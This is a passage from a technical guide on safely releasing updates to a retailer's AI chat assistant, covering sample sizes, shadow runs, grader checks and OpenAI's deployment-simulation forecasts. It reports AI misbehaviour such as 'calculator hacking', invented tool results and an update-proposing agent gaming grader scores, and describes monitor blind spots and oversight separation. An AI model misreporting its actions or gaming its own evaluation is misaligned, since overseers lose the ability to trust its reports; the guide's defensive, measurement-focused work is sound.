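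Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which summarises the previous version, lists what a plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from additional scanners, and require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one on a held-out set from each scanner. The company could release a retrained version that met these conditions. The plan probably wouldn't cover a version for a different disease.

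The current guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and when a modification still requires a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The 2024 version had already added a section on version control (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). The legal basis for such plans extends beyond AI. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* reproduces the relevant section of US law, along with a draft guidance for all types of device. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed that broader guidance as one the agency intended to finalise.

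The plan lists the kinds of change it covers, so a team can't use a rule meant for small updates to approve a large one. Somebody outside the company also reads the acceptance criteria before the results exist. An ordinary company's rule often lacks both features. The retailer has no regulator for its chat assistant, but it can still list the changes its rule covers. That rule might allow new wording in the prompt, while a new tool would require a new rule.

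### How many answers each constraint needs

Start with a clean record. If the true violation rate is *p* and answers are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *N* answers is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*.

Lonkar's simulation had no harmful acceptances in 3,000 campaigns, so the upper limit on their true rate is about 0.001. Likewise, after 300,000 turns without a violation (a turn is one message and its answer), the true rate could still be 1 in 100,000. For a service with 10 million turns a day, that would be 100 violations a day.

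The bound assumes that the grader finds every violation. If it finds only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*N*. Answers from the same conversation tend to fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of answers from separate conversations. With ten answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the retailer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many answers.

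A rule that demands a perfectly clean record also rejects many good candidates. A candidate that leaks an address once in 300,000 answers on average is at a third of the 1 in 100,000 limit, but it has only a 37% chance of producing 300,000 answers without a leak. For less serious violations, the rule can allow a few and use a larger sample. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 4.7/*N* with one violation and 6.3/*N* with two, so the retailer would need about 470,000 or 630,000 answers to show that the rate is within the same limit.

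**Comparing two versions.** Suppose the incumbent breaks a constraint in 0.1% of its answers and the retailer wants to notice if the candidate does so in 0.2%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. This last figure is the test's power. The standard formula for the number of answers from each version is

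*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₂ = 0.002, this gives about 23,500 answers from each version. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small rises are expensive to detect. A rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million answers per version.

In a canary at 5%, the incumbent gives 19 answers for each one from the candidate. The estimate of the incumbent's rate is then much more precise, so the candidate needs only about 16,000 answers. At 100 answers an hour, collecting them still takes almost a week. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests a canary of 24 to 48 hours, which would give the retailer at most 4,800 answers from the candidate at this share of traffic.

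Finding no significant difference in such a small test would not show that the candidate is safe. Suppose each version breaks the constraint 5 times in 4,800 answers. The observed difference is zero, but the margin of error is roughly 0.11 percentage points, so the candidate's rate could still be double the incumbent's. The result is therefore inconclusive under a rule that tolerates a rise of 0.1 points. The retailer needs about 12,400 answers per version to have an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is as good as the incumbent, with a 5% risk of passing one that is worse by 0.1 points.

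**Noticing new misbehaviour.** These calculations assume that the retailer knows what to count. A new kind of misbehaviour has no grader yet, and whoever audits the log may need several examples to recognise a pattern. If an audit needs 10 examples, a sample expected to contain 10 is too small, because about half of such samples contain fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 10, the expected number (*N* times the rate) must be about 15.7.

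Williams and colleagues made this calculation for their audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT turns. They allowed for up to ten new types of misbehaviour at once, which raises 15.7 to about 20 and gives a detectable rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. At 10 million turns a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 290 times a day. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with 10 examples in the sample. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

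At 2,000 messages an hour, the retailer's waiting times are as follows:

| Purpose | Candidate's answers | Shadow run on all traffic | Canary at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate below 1 in 500, with no violations | 1,500 | 45 minutes | 15 hours |
| Detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, with equal samples | 23,500 | 12 hours | 10 days |
| See 10 examples of a behaviour at 1 in 10,000 | 157,000 | 3.3 days | 65 days |
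| Show a rate below 1 in 100,000, with no violations | 300,000 | 6.3 days | 125 days |

The retailer should therefore test its strictest limits in shadow mode whenever a logged answer is enough to show a violation, and reserve the canary for effects that appear only when customers read the answers.

### Repeated looks and repeated proposals

A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team checks the result once. If the retailer runs the test after each day of a ten-day canary and acts on the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. The team can also pass a bad candidate by stopping on the first day it looks good enough.

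The simplest remedy is to plan the number of looks and divide the allowed error rate among them, for example 0.5% for each of ten looks. Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, divide it more efficiently. Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true value, however often the team looks. A fixed operational limit, such as "roll back at the first confirmed leak", needs no such correction, and checking it often can only help.

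Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every answer. Suppose the retailer regards a violation rate of 0.1% as good and 0.2%, its limit, as bad. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. A violation is twice as likely at the bad rate as at the good one, so each violation adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A clean answer is very slightly less likely at the bad rate, so each one subtracts about 0.001. If the retailer accepts a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one, the thresholds are

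pass: ln(0.05 / 0.80) ≈ −2.77,

roll back: ln(0.95 / 0.20) ≈ 1.56.

A candidate with no violations passes after about 2,770 answers, and each violation adds about 690 answers to that requirement. The retailer rolls back if the third violation comes within about the first 520 answers. On average, the test takes about 6,200 answers for a good candidate and 3,500 for a bad one, compared with about 10,000 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The saving depends on having a fixed limit to test against and on the answers being independent. A burst of violations from one odd conversation could trigger a rollback by itself.

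Testing many candidates causes a similar problem even if the team looks at each result only once. Suppose a team tries 40 prompt edits, none of which helps, and each has a 5% chance of passing. On average, two will pass and be promoted on test results that look sound, and the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

If the team knows that it will test 40 candidate edits, it can allow each one a false-pass rate of 0.05/40 = 0.125%. Often nobody knows the number in advance, so Lonkar gives the *j*th candidate a share of the error proportional to 1/*j*². These shares have a finite sum, which keeps the total error within 5% however many candidates follow. The first candidate gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the fortieth 0.002%. The count never restarts, even after a rollback or a change of strategy.

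Later candidates need larger samples as a result. In Lonkar's example, with three measures and a gap of 0.1 to detect, the first candidate needs about 85,000 observations per measure and the hundredth needs about 232,000. Those figures come from a worst-case inequality, so a method that uses the actual variation in the scores could need fewer observations. Even so, the retailer will often do better by testing fewer, more promising edits.

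Each candidate also needs fresh data. If a team reads the failures on its test set and edits the prompt to fix them, the new prompt will do well on that set whether or not it has improved elsewhere. Lonkar separates data for developing candidates, data for choosing between them, and audit data that nobody sees until the candidate, measures and limits are final. Once an audit result has influenced a revision, the revised candidate needs a new audit sample. A log of who saw which results helps enforce this. Companies with live traffic have an advantage because they receive new messages every day. But even with fresh data, teams still need to count attempts, because 40 worthless edits tested on 40 fresh samples produce two false passes on average.

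### Estimating violations too rare to count

The retailer would need 30 million answers without a leak, or almost two years of traffic, to show that its address-leak rate is below 1 in 10 million. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from fewer answers, but each method requires an extra assumption.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a test set. Because a model's answers vary, a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. They therefore estimate each query's probability, *p*, of getting a harmful answer, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed each score. Extending the line gives an estimate of *p* for the worst query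 in a much larger set.

The experiments mostly used Claude models and synthetic requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the settings tested, the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time. The forecast assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Attackers who adapt to the model and customers who find a new use for the assistant both break the first assumption. The experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and the fit depends on ten queries.

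Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one particular query. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity as it runs, which makes harmful answers common, and then correct for the shift. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

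estimate = average of [*p*(original) / *p*(unsafe version)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not).

Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1/5,000 as likely to write each of those. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the retailer had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, it would most likely have seen no harmful ones.

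This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it with single questions on five fairly small models, none of which reason before answering. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the retailer can't use it on a rented model. The estimate will also be too low if the judge misses harmful answers.

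Their results also show that testing one answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. When the model Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording had an even larger effect. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one ordinary paraphrase raised that to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often customers will get harmful answers when they word the request differently.

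*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event when a model's weights are secret, by breaking the event into a chain of less rare ones. The method draws a set of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, generates variations of these, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of the next set pass the second, and 30% of the last set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. In tests that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often a model writes far too much.

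The method generates those prompts as strings of tokens from random numbers, with the help of a second model, and they don't resemble customers' messages. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The retailer could use them to ask whether the candidate is more prone to endless answers than the incumbent, but not to predict how many it will give per day.

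For the address leak, the forecast by Jones and colleagues is probably the most useful of the three. The retailer can take stored messages that mention addresses, run the candidate hundreds of times on each, and extrapolate from the messages with the worst results. A high forecast is a good reason to stop, but a low one is weaker evidence because it depends on the assumptions about customers and the straight line used to extrapolate. A low forecast should therefore not replace the clean record in the promotion rule.

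### When an AI system proposes its own update

Suppose the retailer sets up an agent that reads each day's complaints and proposes a new system prompt every night. After 40 nights it has made 40 proposals, and testing that many raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. An edit that makes answers longer or more confident can also raise the grader's scores without helping customers, and an agent that sees those scores may find such edits even if nobody intends it to.

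Lonkar divides the work between three parties. The agent proposes changes, a separate evaluation service measures them by a fixed procedure, and a governance authority decides which risks and trade-offs are acceptable. If one agent does all three jobs with overlapping evidence, it can confirm its own ideas. The retailer's agent should therefore have no write access to the constraints, the grader, the audit data or the count of earlier attempts. It should also be unable to change itself during the canary, because the version under observation would then differ from the one that passed the audit.

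Lonkar asks for a human decision on only some updates. The organisation sorts changes by risk before testing them, and the risk tier determines who must approve them. Low-impact changes include new wording that leaves permissions and tools alone. Changes to memory or task routing are in the middle tier, and changes involving access to sensitive data, external actions or safety controls are in the top tier. A trained classifier can help with the sorting, but Lonkar advises against relying on it alone where a violation would be unacceptable.

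For its chat assistant, the retailer could let software promote a wording change that meets every constraint, provided the rollback works and the agent cannot choose its own risk tier. A named employee who did not build the agent should decide on anything that affects refunds, customers' data or the agent's permissions, and on any change to the promotion rule. That employee needs to see the failed proposals as well as the successful one. If an edit passes a test at the 5% significance level after 39 others have failed, chance is a likely explanation, and the employee could not tell that from the winning edit's scores alone.

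## Running the candidate on copied traffic

The retailer's promotion rule requires up to 300,000 answers that no customer reads. The retailer can produce them by sending the candidate either copies of live messages or stored messages.

### Copying requests as they arrive

LiteLLM's *A/B Testing* describes live copying in a program that passes requests to models from different suppliers. The operator specifies a "silent model" in addition to the one that serves customers. When a message arrives, the program sends it to the serving model and, in the background, to the silent one. The customer gets the serving model's answer as soon as it is ready, even if the silent model is slow or fails. Despite the page's title, this is shadow mode rather than an A/B test.

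The background call works on its own complete copy of the request, so its changes can't affect the customer's call. LiteLLM also marks the copied call, and any retries and safety checks it triggers, in its logs and cost records. Without the mark, the retailer's error counts and bills would mix the two versions. Ordinary calls have no mark, so a search for calls marked "false" finds nothing. A grader that runs after the copied call has finished also makes unmarked calls, so the retailer has to track the cost of grading separately.

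The copy should request its answer in the same way as the original. Most chat assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. Before version 1.103.0, LiteLLM always requested the silent model's answer in one piece, so the retailer could not have measured how long customers would wait for the first word.

The two versions can interfere with each other outside the routing software. If they share a supplier's limit on tokens per minute, copying all traffic roughly doubles usage, and the supplier may start refusing customers' requests. The retailer should give the candidate its own quota and begin by copying perhaps 1% of messages. It must also keep the candidate's answers out of the conversation history and the assistant's memory, or the incumbent will receive them as input on the next turn.

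LiteLLM can copy each message to several silent models at once. Three candidates then answer exactly the same messages, but the retailer pays for four answers to each message, including the live model's.

### Comparing two answers to the same message

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate answer the same 10,000 messages, and the incumbent breaks a constraint 20 times and the candidate 32 times. If they had answered different messages, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

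Because both versions answered the same messages, the retailer can compare them more precisely. For example, 12 of the messages might have led both versions to break the constraint, 8 only the incumbent and 20 only the candidate. The 12 shared failures don't help distinguish the versions. If the versions were equally prone to fail, the other 28 failures would split between them like 28 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would have a probability of only 3.6%.

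The difference may still come from the test environment. The shadow machines may run different software from the live ones, or use an older copy of the returns policy or a simulated tool. To check, the retailer can send the same messages to a second copy of the incumbent on the shadow machines. If that copy fails about as often as the candidate, the environment is the likelier cause. The retailer has to pay for a third set of answers, but can limit the cost by running the check on a sample.

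### Checking the graders

A grader that is right 99% of the time can still give a badly wrong count of rare violations. Suppose the candidate breaks a constraint in 0.1% of its answers, and the grader catches 80% of violations but also flags 1% of good answers. Among 10,000 answers, it flags 8 real violations and about 100 good answers, so the apparent rate is 1.08%, almost eleven times the true rate.

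If the retailer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.0108 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.001.

This correction is unreliable when violations are rare. If the grader flags 0.9% of good answers but the retailer assumes 1%, the formula gives a negative violation rate. It is safer for people to read all 108 flagged answers without knowing which version wrote each.

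People also need to read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. If they read 1,000 and find no violations, up to 0.3% of the passed answers could still be violations, which is above the retailer's limit of 0.2%. They would have to read about 3,000 without finding a violation to lower that bound to 0.1%.

Using the same grader for two versions cancels out its errors only if they affect both versions equally. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, includes a test in which grading errors may have affected the two versions differently. The score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow. Someone looking only at the scores would have concluded that the new model had a safety problem.

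A grader may also miss misbehaviour that its instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this with its monitor for coding agents by removing one known category at a time from the instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or above on a scale that ends at 4. But it gave fewer than half of them severity 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases at severity 3 and 4. The retailer could run the same check by deleting the line about refund promises from its grader's instructions and seeing whether the grader still flags known false promises.

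### Live copying or replay

| | Live copying | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One extra answer per copied message, at the hours when customers write | One extra answer per chosen message, at any hour |
| Load | Measures response times at real peaks, but may compete with the incumbent for capacity | Leaves the live service alone, but is a poor guide to response times |
| Privacy | The retailer can grade messages at once and delete them | The retailer must keep a store of customers' messages |
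| Freshness | Today's questions, stock and policies | Older questions, which the retailer must match with documents of the same date |

Replaying stored messages is usually the better way to start. The retailer needs more than six days of live traffic to get 300,000 answers, but it could produce them overnight with enough machines and a few weeks of stored messages. It can also rerun the same messages after fixing a fault in the test environment. It can then copy live traffic for a shorter period to check response times and the newest questions.

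Comparing versions on stored messages can be misleading even when the messages are only a month old. If a customer asked in November whether a kettle was in stock, and the candidate looks it up in December, the incumbent and the candidate may give different answers that are both correct. The retailer should save the incumbent's search results and give them to the candidate when it makes the same search.

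Privacy rules also limit what a test can cover. For their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Their rates describe only the remaining traffic, so the study would not have revealed a fault in how a model reads attached files.

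Removing personal details can change the results too. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.5 showed a rise in fabricated facts, but the company suspects that its process for removing identifying details produced false positives, perhaps more for one model than for the other. For example, if software replaces a customer's name and order number with invented ones, a grader may mistake a correct answer for a fabricated one. And if the candidate comes from a new supplier, either method sends customers' messages to another company, so the retailer needs permission before the test.

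### Rules that only log

A new filter or spending limit can go through the same stage. The new rule runs on every request and logs what it would have done, while the old rules stay in force. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal does this in the gateway that connects its staff and applications to language models. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day, so a faulty rule could have interrupted work across the company.

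PayPal's gateway always records what each person spends on each model, and a separate switch controls whether limits have any effect. A pilot, which tries new limits on chosen groups for a fixed period, can be off, in shadow mode or "authoritative". In shadow mode the gateway calculates how much of each limit a person has used but blocks nothing. If the spending rule fails to run in this mode, the gateway only logs the error, but under enforcement it would refuse the request.

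The gateway separates deciding from acting. It collects facts, such as who is making the request, which model they want and how much they have spent, and passes them to a policy engine, which returns a decision but changes nothing itself. Because the engine makes the decision in both shadow and enforcement modes, the shadow log is evidence about the rule that PayPal will later enforce. PayPal used the same separation when it replaced the engine, running the old and new ones side by side while tests checked that their decisions were identical.

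Rules can also be tested by replay. The gateway keeps spending records for each model, so an administrator can apply a draft limit to the current month's records. Suppose the draft is a monthly cap of $200, and 40 developers have already spent more by the 20th. An administrator who skipped this check and switched the cap on would unknowingly cut off all 40 at once, because a new limit counts spending since the start of the month.

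Counting the hypothetical blocks in a log can overstate how many people a limit would affect. A developer who would have been blocked on the 20th keeps working and may send another thousand requests by the end of the month, which adds a thousand blocks to the log for one person. A real block might have sent that person to a cheaper model. PayPal's shadow period is also less hidden than an ordinary shadow run because users can see how close they are to a limit, and some may spend less as a result.

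Sasidharan and colleagues measured the gateway's delay and reliability, but not how many bad rules shadow mode caught. They describe shadow mode for spending limits and pilots. In contrast, if PayPal's filter for personal data can't finish its check, the gateway doesn't send the request.

A log-only trial of such a filter would let sensitive data through unless an older filter was still active, so the retailer can keep its old filter on and run the new one behind it. If the new filter flags 240 of a day's 48,000 answers and reviewers find a private address in 30 of those 240, enforcing it would have wrongly blocked the other 210.

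### Forecasting a release from old conversations

If last month's conversations resemble next month's, the violation rate in a replay should predict the rate after promotion. Williams and colleagues tested this in their "deployment simulation" study, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They worked through five steps:

1. They drew users' messages at random from conversations with the deployed model. For each one, they kept the conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
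2. The candidate wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. They fixed a grader's instructions for each known kind and counted violations. The rate in the simulation was the forecast.
5. After the release, they ran the same graders on real conversations and compared the rates.

Suppose a customer asks about returning a kettle, reads the incumbent's answer and then asks for the refund in cash. The candidate receives all three messages and writes only the fourth, so it continues a conversation that another model began. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

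The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the versions that reason before answering. The study started from conversations with each of the three earlier models to forecast its successor. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Graders tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others covered deception, such as inventing a tool's results. Real conversations give a model few signs that it is being tested, and GPT-5.2 classified real and simulated conversations as tests about equally often.

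Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. For one, they used "Challenging Prompts", OpenAI's existing set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. For the other, they assumed that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI had results from Challenging Prompts for nine categories of harmful content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

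In five of the 13 large changes, only the simulation was right. Three of those concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had produced no unsafe answers from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation was probably better, but there are too few cases to tell by how much.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates of behaviours across 60 pairs, each combining one behaviour category with one model release. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, so if a behaviour's real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

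These figures are less impressive than they look. Some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates common from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 when the simulation is used as the predictor and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

The following rates are per 100,000 replies:

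| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

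Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. A team that trusted it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same. It came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and the statistical test gave p = 0.66. The test used negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. Errors on common behaviours weigh heavily in this score. The simulation's large gain on tool results and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled out, and a loss on calculator hacking left it slightly behind.

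The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes because those matter most for safety. But selecting them afterwards favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one.

Before a release, the retailer would want to know how often the large changes that the simulation predicts occur. The published rates give a rough answer for GPT-5.4. Eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted that the behaviour would become less common, but it became more common. Eight cases are few, but they suggest that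 the retailer should investigate when the simulation predicts a rise and should not relax a safeguard because it predicts a fall.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in these releases. They found it when they later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

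### The registration and its amendments

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, along with the categories, the scoring method and the two weeks of traffic they would use. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the results could not influence the new forecasts, but these forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

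After looking at the results, the team corrected the estimates from Challenging Prompts, the rival method. It also found that GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied into the registration as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation.

| Forecasts | Closer than the previous model's rates | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
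| Registered on 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The forecasts of 6 March are the best guide to what OpenAI could have known before the release, and they had no statistically significant advantage over either method. The April forecasts suggest that a more realistic simulation may do better. The retailer can keep a similar record by dating and saving each forecast before promotion and keeping every later version beside it.

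### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

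forecast / real rate = (forecast / own-conversation rate) × (own-conversation rate / real rate).

Both rates in the first factor come from the same model in the same test environment, so this factor measures only the effect of using old conversations. The second factor measures the effect of the test environment. Suppose the retailer forecasts 6 wrong refund promises per 10,000 answers, the real rate is 12, and the extra simulation gives 10. Then 6/12 = 6/10 × 10/12, so old conversations lowered the forecast by 40% and the test environment lowered it by a further 17%. If one effect raises the forecast and the other lowers it, they can hide each other.

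For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, probably including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test answers and the software that served customers. OpenAI has since corrected this difference. Tools that depend on the outside world, such as web search, are harder to reproduce.

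The retailer can't run this exact check before promotion, because the candidate has no customers yet. But it can replay stored messages to the incumbent that first answered them and compare the violation rate with the live one. If the incumbent breaks a constraint in 0.1% of live answers and 0.3% of replayed ones, the retailer should repair the test environment before trusting any figure for the candidate.

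Old conversations caused smaller errors here, perhaps because people used successive GPT-5 models in similar ways. A new tool or a new kind of customer could change the conversations much more. Rates also varied while a model stayed in place, and the study's median variation within one deployment was larger than its median change between successive deployments, although the most variable categories showed the reverse. OpenAI updated system prompts during this time, so changes in users' requests explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may give better forecasts than a long history.

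### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to roughly rank problems from common to rare, but not to check a limit such as one in 500.

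Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge deception. Without it, the mean error on the deception categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat came from an older version of ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour.

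A retailer without stored messages could similarly begin with public conversations, but few of them will concern kettles and refunds. A few thousand of its own messages would probably be more useful, since the study's forecasts were better when the conversations resembled those after release.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI had already used the method for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, using conversations with GPT-5.4. It estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break OpenAI's harassment rules before other safeguards acted. OpenAI called the method experimental because GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates sometimes differed considerably.

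In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast about the same amount of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. This time OpenAI compared two simulations with each other, so that faults in the test environment would affect both models. It found two statistically significant changes, with disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed answers about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

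OpenAI also ran the control with GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, and the median error was 1.2-fold. To judge whether such errors reflect a faulty simulation, it calculated how far two rates would differ by chance alone. If the simulation and the real traffic contain *a* and *b* violations, their ratio should stay within the following range 90% of the time:

e^(±1.645 / √*k*), where *k* = 1 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

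With 10 violations in each, *k* is 5 and the rates can differ by a factor of 2.1 by chance. With 1,000 in each, they should differ by no more than about 8%. Most of the errors fell within the range.

This control uses the old model to test the environment, so it does not test whether the forecast for the new model came true. OpenAI could not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly because it had changed the simulation too much since April. The harassment forecast, for example, fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall, so much of that drop probably comes from changes in measurement.

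thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from challenging prompts towards rates in ordinary traffic, because for most of these categories the typical output matters more than what a determined user can extract. The argument is weaker for rare and severe harms, which a sample of ordinary conversations may not contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports harmful content on challenging prompts, and uses simulation to forecast misbehaviour in the company's internal coding work, where another model has to stand in for the tools.

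The retailer should keep the old simulation software and grader instructions in the release record so that it can score its forecasts. When it improves either, it can run the old and new versions together for one release, using the old version to check the last forecast and the new one as the starting point for the next.

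## Staging agents that can act

To simulate a chat model's next answer, a company needs only the conversation so far. To simulate an agent, it also needs the replies from the agent's tools, and each reply affects what the agent does next. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle. The retailer's candidate looks up the order, sees that the customer paid with a gift card, checks whether the card is still valid, and issues a refund. If the incumbent never checked the card, the incumbent's log contains no reply to that call.

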